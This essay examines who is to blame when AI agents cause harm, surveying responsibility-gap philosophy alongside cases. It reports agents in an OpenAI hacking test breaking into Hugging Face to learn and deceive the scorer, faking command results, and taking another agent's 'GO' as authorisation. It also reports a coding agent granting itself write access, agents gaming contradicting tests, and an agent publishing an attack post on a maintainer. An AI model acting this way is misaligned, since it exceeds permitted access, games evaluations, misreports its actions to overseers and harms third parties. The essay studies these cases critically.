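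Many agents recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was not part of their task. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that other agents were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation even though no human had authorised anything.

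Some agents declined. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely limited what agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to alert one.

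The set-up around a model seems to strongly affect whether it acts outside its task. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the standing instructions and harness from OpenAI's products, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It also changed the instructions and the harness together, so it is unclear which made the difference. Still, the tasks were no easier in the production set-up, so their difficulty cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour.

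### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI (2026), in its first public account on 21 July, said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, also reported it as a break-in to cheat on a test. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she too expected to find agents stealing answer keys when she began investigating.

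The records showed that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting flags because they believed the scoring system would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The instructions had warned them of this, and the published paper on ExploitGym described such a check. So most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

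OpenAI's August account includes much of this. In it, OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident, but adds that many agents carried on for days after finding their flags because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and the evidence for choosing between them is rough. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

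They also put more weight on the agents' willingness to help one another, sometimes even when this set back their own tasks. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to earlier training in which agents had learned to work together, and says that rewards for cheating in training may have contributed to the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not test either explanation because their investigation did not cover the agents' training.

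The accounts also differ on the agents' attempts to cover their tracks. OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, though all were small tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people investigating the incident had to rely on the same transcripts.

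On either account this was an unusual case of reward hacking, because the agents could already satisfy the real measure of success and put great effort into satisfying one that did not exist. OpenAI set the goal, but the agents partly worked out for themselves what would count as reaching it.

### Narrow goals and wide means

The agents were assigned the very narrow goal of retrieving one piece of data from one program. That narrowness alone did little to restrict their conduct, because a goal rules out only actions that don't help to achieve it, and a great many actions might help to retrieve a piece of data, including breaking into another company.

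The incident does not fit this conclusion perfectly, because the instructions also limited the means. They allowed the agents to use only one flaw in one program, so both the task and the permitted means were narrow. But the agents could do much more than this, since they shared a service with a route to the internet, some could run for days, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because written limits on the means may not constrain an agent either if it can ignore them and nothing stops it.

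Not every agent kept to its narrow goal. One wrote that its task had begun as a hacking challenge but had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others ended their own runs early, or risked doing so, to gather information for the group. By then they were giving up OpenAI's goal for other agents' tasks, rather than pursuing it by unexpected means.

### A failure of security?

Some commentators think discussion of what agents pursue is irrelevant. The security company Bitdefender argued that OpenAI had simply failed to isolate its testing system, and that reports of an AI "going rogue" missed this. A commentary in Lawfare similarly complained that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran.

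This view has considerable merit. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, and in June staff let a test continue after linking it to suspicious activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The test was also unusual because OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had turned off the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would behave like this.

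Poor isolation let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. An ordinary program in the same sandbox would have carried out its instructions without exploiting the flaws in Artifactory. The agents working on the spreadsheet and the social media post also tried to get around the limits of their environment, though neither task involved hacking.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue and now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The agents' chains of thought support the new explanation, even though it might also suit a company whose security had failed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents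 become more capable.

The two explanations are compatible. Proper isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried, but the agents also would not have exploited the weak isolation if they had stopped when they found a task impossible. The agents' choice of means does not excuse OpenAI, which chose the tasks and the computing budgets and chose to leave out safeguards.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, accepts that this was reward hacking but still recommends a security remedy. It argues that nobody can list everything a model might try next, so organisations should enforce limits from outside the model instead of trying to predict its behaviour. The gardening club's secretary had the same difficulty when she tried to list what her agent must not do.

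## Whether anyone has enough control to be blamed

Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and Andrew Bird says he never told his agent to cancel a stranger's place. If people deserve blame only for what they control, perhaps nobody deserves it in either case. Andreas Matthias first made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which coined the term "responsibility gap". Philosophers have since debated it at length.

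The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine do not have enough control over what it does.
3. So nobody deserves blame for what it does.

The conclusion also requires that the machine itself is not to blame, which Matthias takes for granted. He uses "control" to mean that a person knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has suitable alternatives, so his control condition includes much of the knowledge condition.

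He thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes how the machine will react, so an operator who follows it can decide what happens. Someone who lights a candle and burns the house down is to blame, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the flow of passengers and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has altered its own settings since it left the factory. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this one isn't a sign of bad workmanship. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines, so he did not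 want to ban them. He wanted a moral and legal response other than blaming people for what they could not control.

Today's AI agents only partly fit this picture. The lift gradually learned where to wait, but the model inside an agent usually stays the same while it works. Bird's agent came across a booking system that accepted the command to cancel bookings, and used it. Bird lacked control over the means mainly because he had not specified them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the argument to AI agents, pointing out that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does. But blame does not require complete control, so the dispute is about how much is enough. A cyclist on a wet road does not have complete control of the bicycle, but may still be to blame for hitting someone.

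### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that the machine understands the situation and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The bombing would be a war crime if a human pilot had done it, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial.

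The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may depend as much on that experience as on its original programming. Sparrow compares holding the programmers responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

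The commander looks like a better candidate for blame, but the more freely a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer who ordered its use. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place, because whoever orders the shelling accepts that some will miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons of his day but fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choice without determining it.

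Sparrow thinks it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a kind of suffering that people could pity. A machine might be clever enough to choose targets long before it could suffer in that way, if it ever could. He concludes that weapons that choose their own targets are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He also believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he thinks it would be wrong to use them.

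Sparrow's argument works only if a weapon can be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility, yet not developed enough to bear any itself. To show that this is possible, he points to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison also counts against him, because if a commander arms a ten-year-old who then shoots a prisoner, hardly anyone would say that nobody is to blame. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for arming the child, not for the shooting. Much of the later debate is about whether that distinction matters.

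### Guidance control

Matthias based his idea of control on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who distinguish two kinds. Regulative control is the power to bring about either of two outcomes. Guidance control is the power to steer what actually happens, and a person can have it without any alternative. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and her instructor would have made the turn if she had not. She could not have made the car go left, but she steered it herself and for her own reasons, so she is the one who should apologise if she drives through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian.

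Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for responsibility. Guidance control requires that the process producing the action be the person's own, which rules out hypnosis, for example. The process must also respond to reasons, so that the person can recognise a good reason to act differently, including a moral one, and act on it.

A delegator normally has guidance control over the act of delegating. Bird decided what he wanted and typed the question himself, and a good reason might have stopped him, such as a friend telling him that the agent had just got round the gym's rules. His control over the cancellation was much weaker, because the process that selected it took place in the model rather than in his own thinking, and he couldn't weigh the reasons against a step he didn't know about.

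One might try to extend guidance control through the agent by asking whether it would have behaved differently if the delegator's reasons had been different. This idea is part of a standard called meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that an agent can respond to a person's immediate reasons and miss the wider ones. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes perfectly without following its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Bird's agent responded to his immediate reason for writing, which was to move up the list. If he also generally wished not to take other people's places, the agent did not respond to that.

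Approving every step would restore the delegator's control but save her little work. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. To get control of her inbox, she gives up control over what is sent in her name. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand draw on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci to argue that people often delegate because they want more control over results.

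### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that blame requires control but argues that the commander has it. His test is stricter than guidance control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order. By this test, an officer who tells a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls the outcome, even though a machine carries out the attack.

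Now suppose the order is to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate target, and the weapon destroys a truck. In slightly different conditions it would have chosen another truck or none, so the officer did not control the destruction of this one. But the officer did control whether anything in the region was at risk, because without the order the weapon would have attacked nothing. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to make the officer responsible for taking the risk. He compares the officer to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground.

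The killer is an easier case than most delegators, partly because he wants someone to die. Himmelreich uses a mountain rescue, in which the injured climber and one of the rescuers are killed, to argue that a delegator can be answerable without bad intentions. The commander who ordered the rescue wanted everyone to survive but still has to explain why it was worth the risk. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on what evidence was available and how carefully they decided. Control over a risk can therefore make a delegator answerable, but it isn't enough to make them blameworthy.

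The killer also knows exactly what the two possible results are. The gardening club's secretary gave the agent only a goal for a ten-step job, and so set off one of more than a million courses of action, many of which she had never thought of. She controlled whether one of them would happen, but that control means less as the range of possible actions widens. At the extreme, she would have controlled only whether the agent did anything.

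Himmelreich's solution also has a consequence that some philosophers reject. If officers are responsible for the risk and not for the particular result, two officers who give the same order in the same circumstances are equally responsible, even if one weapon destroys a school bus and the other returns without firing. These philosophers hold the first officer responsible for the bus, although only luck separates the two. They give up the premise that blame requires control. Those who think people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements and attitudes, whether or not they controlled it, also give up this premise. On their view, the fact that Bird did not choose the cancellation would matter less than whether he cared about the other people on the list.

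### Tracing blame to the decision to delegate

Delegators do control the decision to grant latitude, so one can try to trace blame back to that decision, as one traces a drunk driver's blame back to his decision to drink. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that philosophers who see a responsibility gap often overlook such earlier choices. The person at fault need not be the one who directly causes the harm. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for the crash even if someone else was driving. If a self-driving car hits someone, the fault may lie with engineers who were negligent years before.

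They also reject the worry that companies could use the gap to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine to do something wrong for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

This resolves many apparent gaps. One can criticise OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards, for example, without supposing that anyone controlled each command the agents ran. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift did, but an injured passenger might not see much difference.

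But tracing works only if the earlier choice deserves blame, and in everyday delegation that choice may be too small and ordinary to deserve much. Suppose that one in every 100,000 requests leads an agent to cause £1 million of damage, and that nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The expected damage from each request is £10. The unlucky delegator took the same risk as the other 99,999 and was no more careless than they were. She deserves very little blame if blame depends on her choice, but a great deal if it depends on the harm, even though all she did was type one sentence.

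Paying for the damage is easier than assigning blame. A fund would cover the damage if all 100,000 delegators paid in £10, and Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Blame does not add up in the same way, because 100,000 people who are each slightly careless do not amount to one person who is very careless. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign to people and the amount that strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. This definition includes the delegators' case because it allows for a gap even when somebody is partly to blame.

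Small choices sometimes justify heavy blame. People severely blame a driver who looks at her phone for two seconds and kills a cyclist, even though many drivers do the same every day without hurting anyone. She knew the danger and could have kept her eyes on the road. Someone who delegates to an AI agent, however, may be using an ordinary product in the ordinary way, with no idea which requests are dangerous. Blame depends more on what that person could have known than on how long the request took to type. Tracing will therefore work better as the dangers become familiar, and it works least well when a harm surprises nearly everyone.

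### A bounded job and a broad one

Suppose the treasurer of a village hall gives an agent access to the hall's bank account and email. She could tell it to pay a £420 electricity bill by bank transfer on Friday, or to cut the hall's running costs by a fifth before spring. Given the second instruction, the agent finds that insurance is one of the largest expenses and cancels the policy by email. In January a visitor slips on the steps, and there is no insurer to pay her claim.

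| Step | Pay the bill | Cut running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use an agent | Treasurer | Treasurer |
| Giving it access | Treasurer | Treasurer |
| Setting the goal | Treasurer | Treasurer sets the target, but the agent decides which costs the hall can do without |
| Choosing the means | Treasurer | Agent |
| Choosing when to act | Treasurer | Agent |
| Carrying out the action | Agent | Agent |
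| Checking the result | Treasurer compares one payment with one bill | Treasurer has to notice that something is missing |

Things can go wrong in the bounded version too. The agent might pay £4,200 instead of £420, and the treasurer would not have controlled that either. But her instruction shows that this is a malfunction, like the exploding candle, so she can look for a fault in the product. Matthias's traditional scheme still works reasonably well here, even though the product is an AI agent.

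Blame is harder to assign for the cancelled insurance. The agent did what the user asked, so it is hard to call the cancellation a malfunction and blame the manufacturer. But she didn't choose to cancel the insurance, and she may have assumed that nobody would count it as an avoidable cost. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger when the agent decides which costs to cut, how and when.

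It gains none from the other steps. In both versions the treasurer decided to use an agent and gave it full access to the bank account and the email. If the agent didn't need both, the excess access was her doing. She could also have read the hall's outgoing messages, and she had more reason to do so after giving a vague instruction than a precise one. If the agent had told her in November that it had cancelled the policy, and she had done nothing, she could hardly plead lack of control in January, because she would have had two months to buy another policy.

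Latitude over time can remove even these opportunities. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that people have come to trust to settle one kind of dispute, and that keeps running after its owner is gone. It may then have no human operator. Something similar could happen at the village hall if the treasurer resigned without telling anyone about the agent. Her successor would not know there was anything to check, and responsibility would have to trace back to the former treasurer's failure to switch the agent off or hand it over.

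### Whether the gap is real

Some critics think the idea of a responsibility gap is confused. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that this is a contradiction. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, there must be someone to blame. If there is nobody to blame, the harm was an accident, as when a careful, sober driver hits someone because the sun was in her eyes.

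This argument works against their own definition, but not against every other. Himmelreich defines a gap, without contradiction, as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a system did, although a human who did the same thing would have been. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that an adult is the wrong comparison, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, whom people accept is not to blame. The objection is fair for the machine, but when a young child does serious damage, people also want to know who was supposed to be watching.

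Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic about AI. According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Königs accepts that autonomous robots produce responsibility gaps but does not think these have to be a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe his position as the view that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Champagne thinks this compromise is unstable, because accepting that there is a gap in responsibility means accepting that something is wrong. He compares a gap that isn't a problem to a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. His objection is mostly to the word "gap". People who find these cases tolerable could call them something else without making the victims any better or worse off.

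The optimistic view is more convincing about compensation than about blame. Institutions already pay for some harms that were nobody's fault. But a person whose insurance claim succeeds may still want somebody to admit fault, which an insurer can't do.

Daniel Tigard stated his position in the title of a 2021 paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, he develops a forward-looking, corrective kind of responsibility. The treasurer can take this on by buying new insurance, helping the visitor and changing the agent's instructions, whether or not she deserves blame. This is often what matters most after an accident. But Matthias could still be right about blame, because people can put right things that were never their fault.

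Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a mathematical proof that accountability can fail. They require that nobody be responsible without having contributed causally or beyond what they could predict, that at least one party have a more than trivial share, and that the shares account for the whole outcome. They prove that in their model, no system that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet all these requirements once the AI agents exceed a certain level of autonomy and at least one feedback loop includes both humans and AI agents. If nobody can predict much, nobody can bear much responsibility, but the shares still have to add up to the whole. Anyone who thinks that some harms are partly accidental can avoid this conflict by dropping the requirement that the shares account for the whole outcome. The proof is therefore a good reason to choose between the requirements, but it doesn't establish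 that blame someone deserves goes unassigned.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's language models are not agents. For Sarma, a real agent can treat some actions as forbidden whatever the benefit, and can stop when it is about to take one. A language model trained with rewards cannot, because the training converts all its values into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the model will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma concludes that such a system is only a sophisticated instrument, so accountability falls entirely on people.

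Even if Sarma is right about language models, the responsibility gap may remain. Sparrow also denied that the machine could be responsible, and then asked whether any human being had enough control. Even if the treasurer's agent is an instrument, she may not have controlled what happened to the insurance. Sarma warns that when organisations make staff check AI output under severe time pressure, the staff lose the ability to judge it properly, and accountability can become "structurally impossible". This is hard to distinguish from a responsibility gap, although organisations create it by how they use AI and could avoid it.

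Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, also compares AI systems to instruments, but he accepts that they are agents of a minimal kind. Animals are too, and people who use animals as instruments don't escape responsibility. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour is responsible for the bite even if the dog chooses where to bite. This is a counterexample to the claim that another agent's choice always breaks the link between a person and a harm. Köhler applies the comparison to systems that work under supervision. It is less helpful when nobody has checked on an agent for months, or when the person wanted something harmless. Bird was more like someone who sends a dog to fetch a stick and finds that it has taken one from a child.

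### Four gaps and a control gap

People in this debate sometimes disagree because they are asking about different kinds of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, each with its own causes:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody deserves blame for a harm that seems to call for it.
- **Moral accountability gap:** people cannot understand or explain to one another what they have done with the help of an AI system.
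- **Public accountability gap:** citizens cannot get an adequate explanation of what a public body has done with AI.
- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who design and use AI are not aware of their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with gaps in culpability, where a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be blamed. Such a gap tends to widen as an agent gains latitude over means, because the harmful step is further from anything a person chose. But it stops widening when granting that latitude is itself reckless, as when a treasurer tells an agent to save money by any method it likes and never to bother her with the details. More latitude then strengthens the case for blaming her.

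The gap in moral accountability widens more steadily, because each step the treasurer didn't see is another she may be unable to explain, even if nothing goes wrong. Logs help if someone can follow them. If someone asked her why the hall has no insurance, she could find the email that cancelled it, but perhaps not a reason she would be willing to defend.

Public accountability depends less on how much latitude a system has. New York City's chatbot could only answer questions, but business owners still had grounds to ask the city why the chatbot had told employers they could take workers' tips. A council that uses a simple, tightly restricted program may be unable to explain its decisions because the supplier keeps the method secret. Giving a public body's AI agent more latitude can make the problem worse, but restricting the agent would not make the supplier disclose the method.

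Active responsibility is easily lost when a job changes hands. Before the treasurer used an agent, someone on the committee probably renewed the insurance every year. Once the agent took over the hall's costs, everyone could assume the agent was handling the renewal. This gap widens as an agent gets more latitude over goals and time, because more duties pass to it without anyone listing them. It is also the easiest gap to narrow, since the committee can ask a member to check the policy.

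*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that the real problem with these systems is the risk they create, not a shortage of blame. It calls this problem a control gap. Moral control, as the paper defines it, is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap when it has less of this ability than it should. A machine without moral understanding has one when it does not behave enough as if it had this ability. A drunk driver has a control gap, and so might a self-driving car whose makers never prepared it for ice.

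There is a control gap when an agent exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people may reasonably demand more of machines than of human beings, whose failings are partly unavoidable. The people who design, make and regulate the machines, and those who shape the conditions in which the machines work, have a duty to prevent these gaps. Anyone who neglects this duty may be indirectly to blame if someone is hurt as a result. If they have all done what they should and the remaining risk was acceptable, any harm is an accident.

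This approach has a practical advantage over asking whom to blame, because a control gap can exist before anything has gone wrong. If the agent was prone to cancel the insurance without asking, it was already unsafe when the treasurer gave it the job, whether or not anyone later slipped on the steps. But it is hard to decide how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say this depends on the context, and people who disagree about how much is acceptable will also disagree about whether there is a control gap.

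The control gap is also the gap most directly tied to how much latitude an agent has. An agent that can only pay one electricity bill needs hardly any moral judgement to be safe, but one that decides what a village hall can do without needs about as much as the treasurer has.

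## What the delegator can foresee and what the delegator intends

If the village hall's committee asks the treasurer why there was no insurance in January, she will probably say it never occurred to her that the agent might cancel it. She is appealing to the knowledge condition, and her excuse works only if she neither knew nor should have known what might happen. This excuse is different from a lack of control, because she could have stopped the agent if she had known what it was about to do.

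*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems by attacking them, argues that users who delegate to an agent stay responsible for its foreseeable actions. That claim leaves open what exactly users must be able to foresee. The treasurer could not have predicted that the agent would email the insurer on a particular day, but she could easily have predicted that an agent told to cut costs might cut something the hall needed.

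### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The more latitude an agent has, the more these two sorts of prediction differ. The gardening club's ten-step job had over a million possible courses of action. Suppose that 2 per cent of them, about 21,000, would insult a member, and that the agent is equally likely to take any course. The secretary has almost no chance of guessing who will be insulted or how. But she can work out that the risk of some insult is 2 per cent per job, and that over fifty such jobs the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real courses of action are not equally likely, and nobody would know the true percentage. Still, someone who leaves an agent running for months can be fairly sure that it will do something of the sort, without knowing what.

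In ordinary morality, blame for a harm usually requires foresight only of the kind of harm. A driver who speeds through a village and hits a child is to blame even if he didn't foresee hitting that particular child. It would be odd to require foresight of the particular harm, because delegators could then avoid blame by taking less care and giving vaguer instructions, which make each particular harm harder to predict.

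It can be hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. One reasonable test is whether foreseeing the harm under a given description would have pointed to a sensible precaution against it. "Something might go wrong" fails this test because it is true of any tool, even a bread knife, and suggests no particular precaution. But if the treasurer had foreseen that the agent might cancel a contract the hall depends on, a sensible precaution would have been to tell it to ask before cancelling anything, which would have saved the policy.

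A developer and a user may be able to foresee different things under this test. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, point out that a developer may know in general that a model could suggest ways to attack banks, but not be able to foresee a particular hack by a particular user. The general knowledge is enough reason for the developer to test whether the model makes such suggestions.

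People can also foresee more as incidents accumulate. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) warned that agents with ambiguous goals might take dangerous shortcuts that developers could not anticipate. One AI research assistant had tried to rewrite the code that imposed a time limit on it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' complaints into recognised types of failure. Under "security circumvention", one user reports that a coding agent gave itself write access to a directory after being told it was read-only. Anyone who has read a few of these accounts still cannot predict the next shortcut, but can hardly claim to be surprised by it. Most people who use agents have not read them, which raises the question of how much they ought to find out.

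### Ignorance that someone is to blame for

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for being ignorant. In a 1983 article, Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know that he is doing harm, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journal, which had recently explained the danger.

Some philosophers hold that such ignorance is culpable only if the person realised at some earlier point that they were wrong not to find out. On this view, the doctor is to blame for leaving the journal unopened only if he knew at the time that he should read it. This seems too lenient, because it would blame a delegator who worried about what her agent might do and then didn't check, but excuse one who never thought about other people at all. The more common view is that ignorance is culpable if a reasonable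 person in the same position would have checked.

How much checking is reasonable depends on how much effort it takes and what is at stake. Sometimes one more sentence in the instructions is enough. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports experiments in which coding agents were told to follow a specification and to make all the tests pass, when one test contradicted the specification. Five of the models usually made that test pass anyway, in 88 per cent of the comparable runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating which requirement came first, no model cheated in 280 runs. A user who knows about the conflict has little excuse for leaving that sentence out, but users can't write it if they haven't noticed the conflict. Constant checking also takes time. One person quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* spent most of a session clicking through an agent's requests for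 confirmation.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free and widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking him for the rejection.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published parts of their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that Andrew Bird used to book his pilates classes, and it switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and described this as a "social experiment". The agent also had instructions to blog often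 about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

According to the statement, the operator did not order the attack and did not read the post before it appeared. (One line says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".)

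The operator also shared the agent's personality file, about a page of plain English. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not "stand down" when right. The section headed as the only real rule contained a ban on being an "asshole" or leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The last line was an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned who it was. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down first appeared in the file.

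Shambaugh put the odds that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval at 75 per cent, that the operator ordered or approved it at 20 per cent, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), he reports that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, which one person could not easily have kept up, and that it published the attack eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous, there are no logs beyond the agent's public activity, and the operator could have sent it instructions during those hours. The percentages are the judgement of the person the agent attacked, though he sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation quite fully.

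### What the operator should have known

Assuming the statement is true, the operator would not be to blame for the post's appearance if blame required foresight of the particular harm. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would go after Scott Shambaugh, and Shambaugh notes that this type of attack had not happened before.

However, the excuse covers only the time before the operator knew about the post. After that, the operator no longer had to predict the harm to Shambaugh and could have taken the post down. The agent had sent its operator messages about the bad reception of its comment, which linked to the post, and the operator replied, "you should act more professional." The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not later explain why.

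If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for fault, the operator was at fault before the agent wrote anything. Maintainers often turn down code, so an agent that submits fixes to many projects is certain to have some rejected. This agent had a blog, instructions to write about its dealings with the projects, and an operator who did not want to hear about disputes. A hostile post about a maintainer was a fairly natural result. Telling the agent not to write about named people would probably have prevented it, and reading posts before publication certainly would have.

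Shambaugh thinks that if the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack was a predictable result, even if unintended. It may seem more predictable in hindsight than it was. He also notes how ordinary the file is, and quotes a blogger who calls it "a very tame configuration". Many people reading it in January would have found it silly rather than dangerous. The agent's ability to publish anything without someone reading it first was a stronger reason to expect trouble.

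The operator could answer that the agent wrote the combative lines itself. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably supplied some lines and the agent added or changed others. But the operator had allowed the agent to edit the file and seems not to have kept track of it, though it could be read in a couple of minutes. This is culpable ignorance much like the doctor's. Telling the agent "Dont ask me" is worse than leaving a journal unread, because the agent was offering information and the operator was telling it to stop.

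The operator had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking. This is strong evidence that they foresaw some danger from the agent, but there is no sign that they took a comparable precaution to protect anyone else.

In a comment that Shambaugh calls confused, the agent argued that its operator was less responsible because the advice not to argue with maintainers came only after the incident. But an employer who gives no guidance until someone has been hurt is usually more to blame than one who gave it at the start.

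### The operator who got away with it

Other people were running OpenClaw agents at the time, and some may have written sillier files and supervised their agents even less. Suppose one of them made the same choices as this operator, with the same knowledge, but the maintainer happened to accept the agent's fix. There would be no quarrel, no post and nothing for that person to apologise for, yet it is hard to see why either operator should deserve more blame than the other.

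This is the problem of moral luck, which the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named in 1976. It also arose with the two officers who gave the same order, but only one of whose weapons destroyed a school bus. One solution is that the unlucky person is to blame for more things without being a worse person or deserving harsher treatment. On this view, Rathbun's operator and the lucky operator are both to blame for being equally careless, but only Rathbun's operator is also to blame for the attack.

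Luck explains less in this case than it might seem to. When a kind of harm is likely over many jobs, an operator might avoid it for a week by luck, but probably not for a year. After the attack, Rathbun's operator also had to choose whether to take the post down and stop the agent, which the lucky operator never had to do. The next six days were the operator's own doing, so it is fair to blame the operator for handling them badly, even if the attack itself was bad luck.

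### Setting a goal and letting the machine cheat

The delegators discussed so far have been careless at worst. Another delegator might leave an instruction vague on purpose, because they want the wrongdoing but would rather not ask for it.

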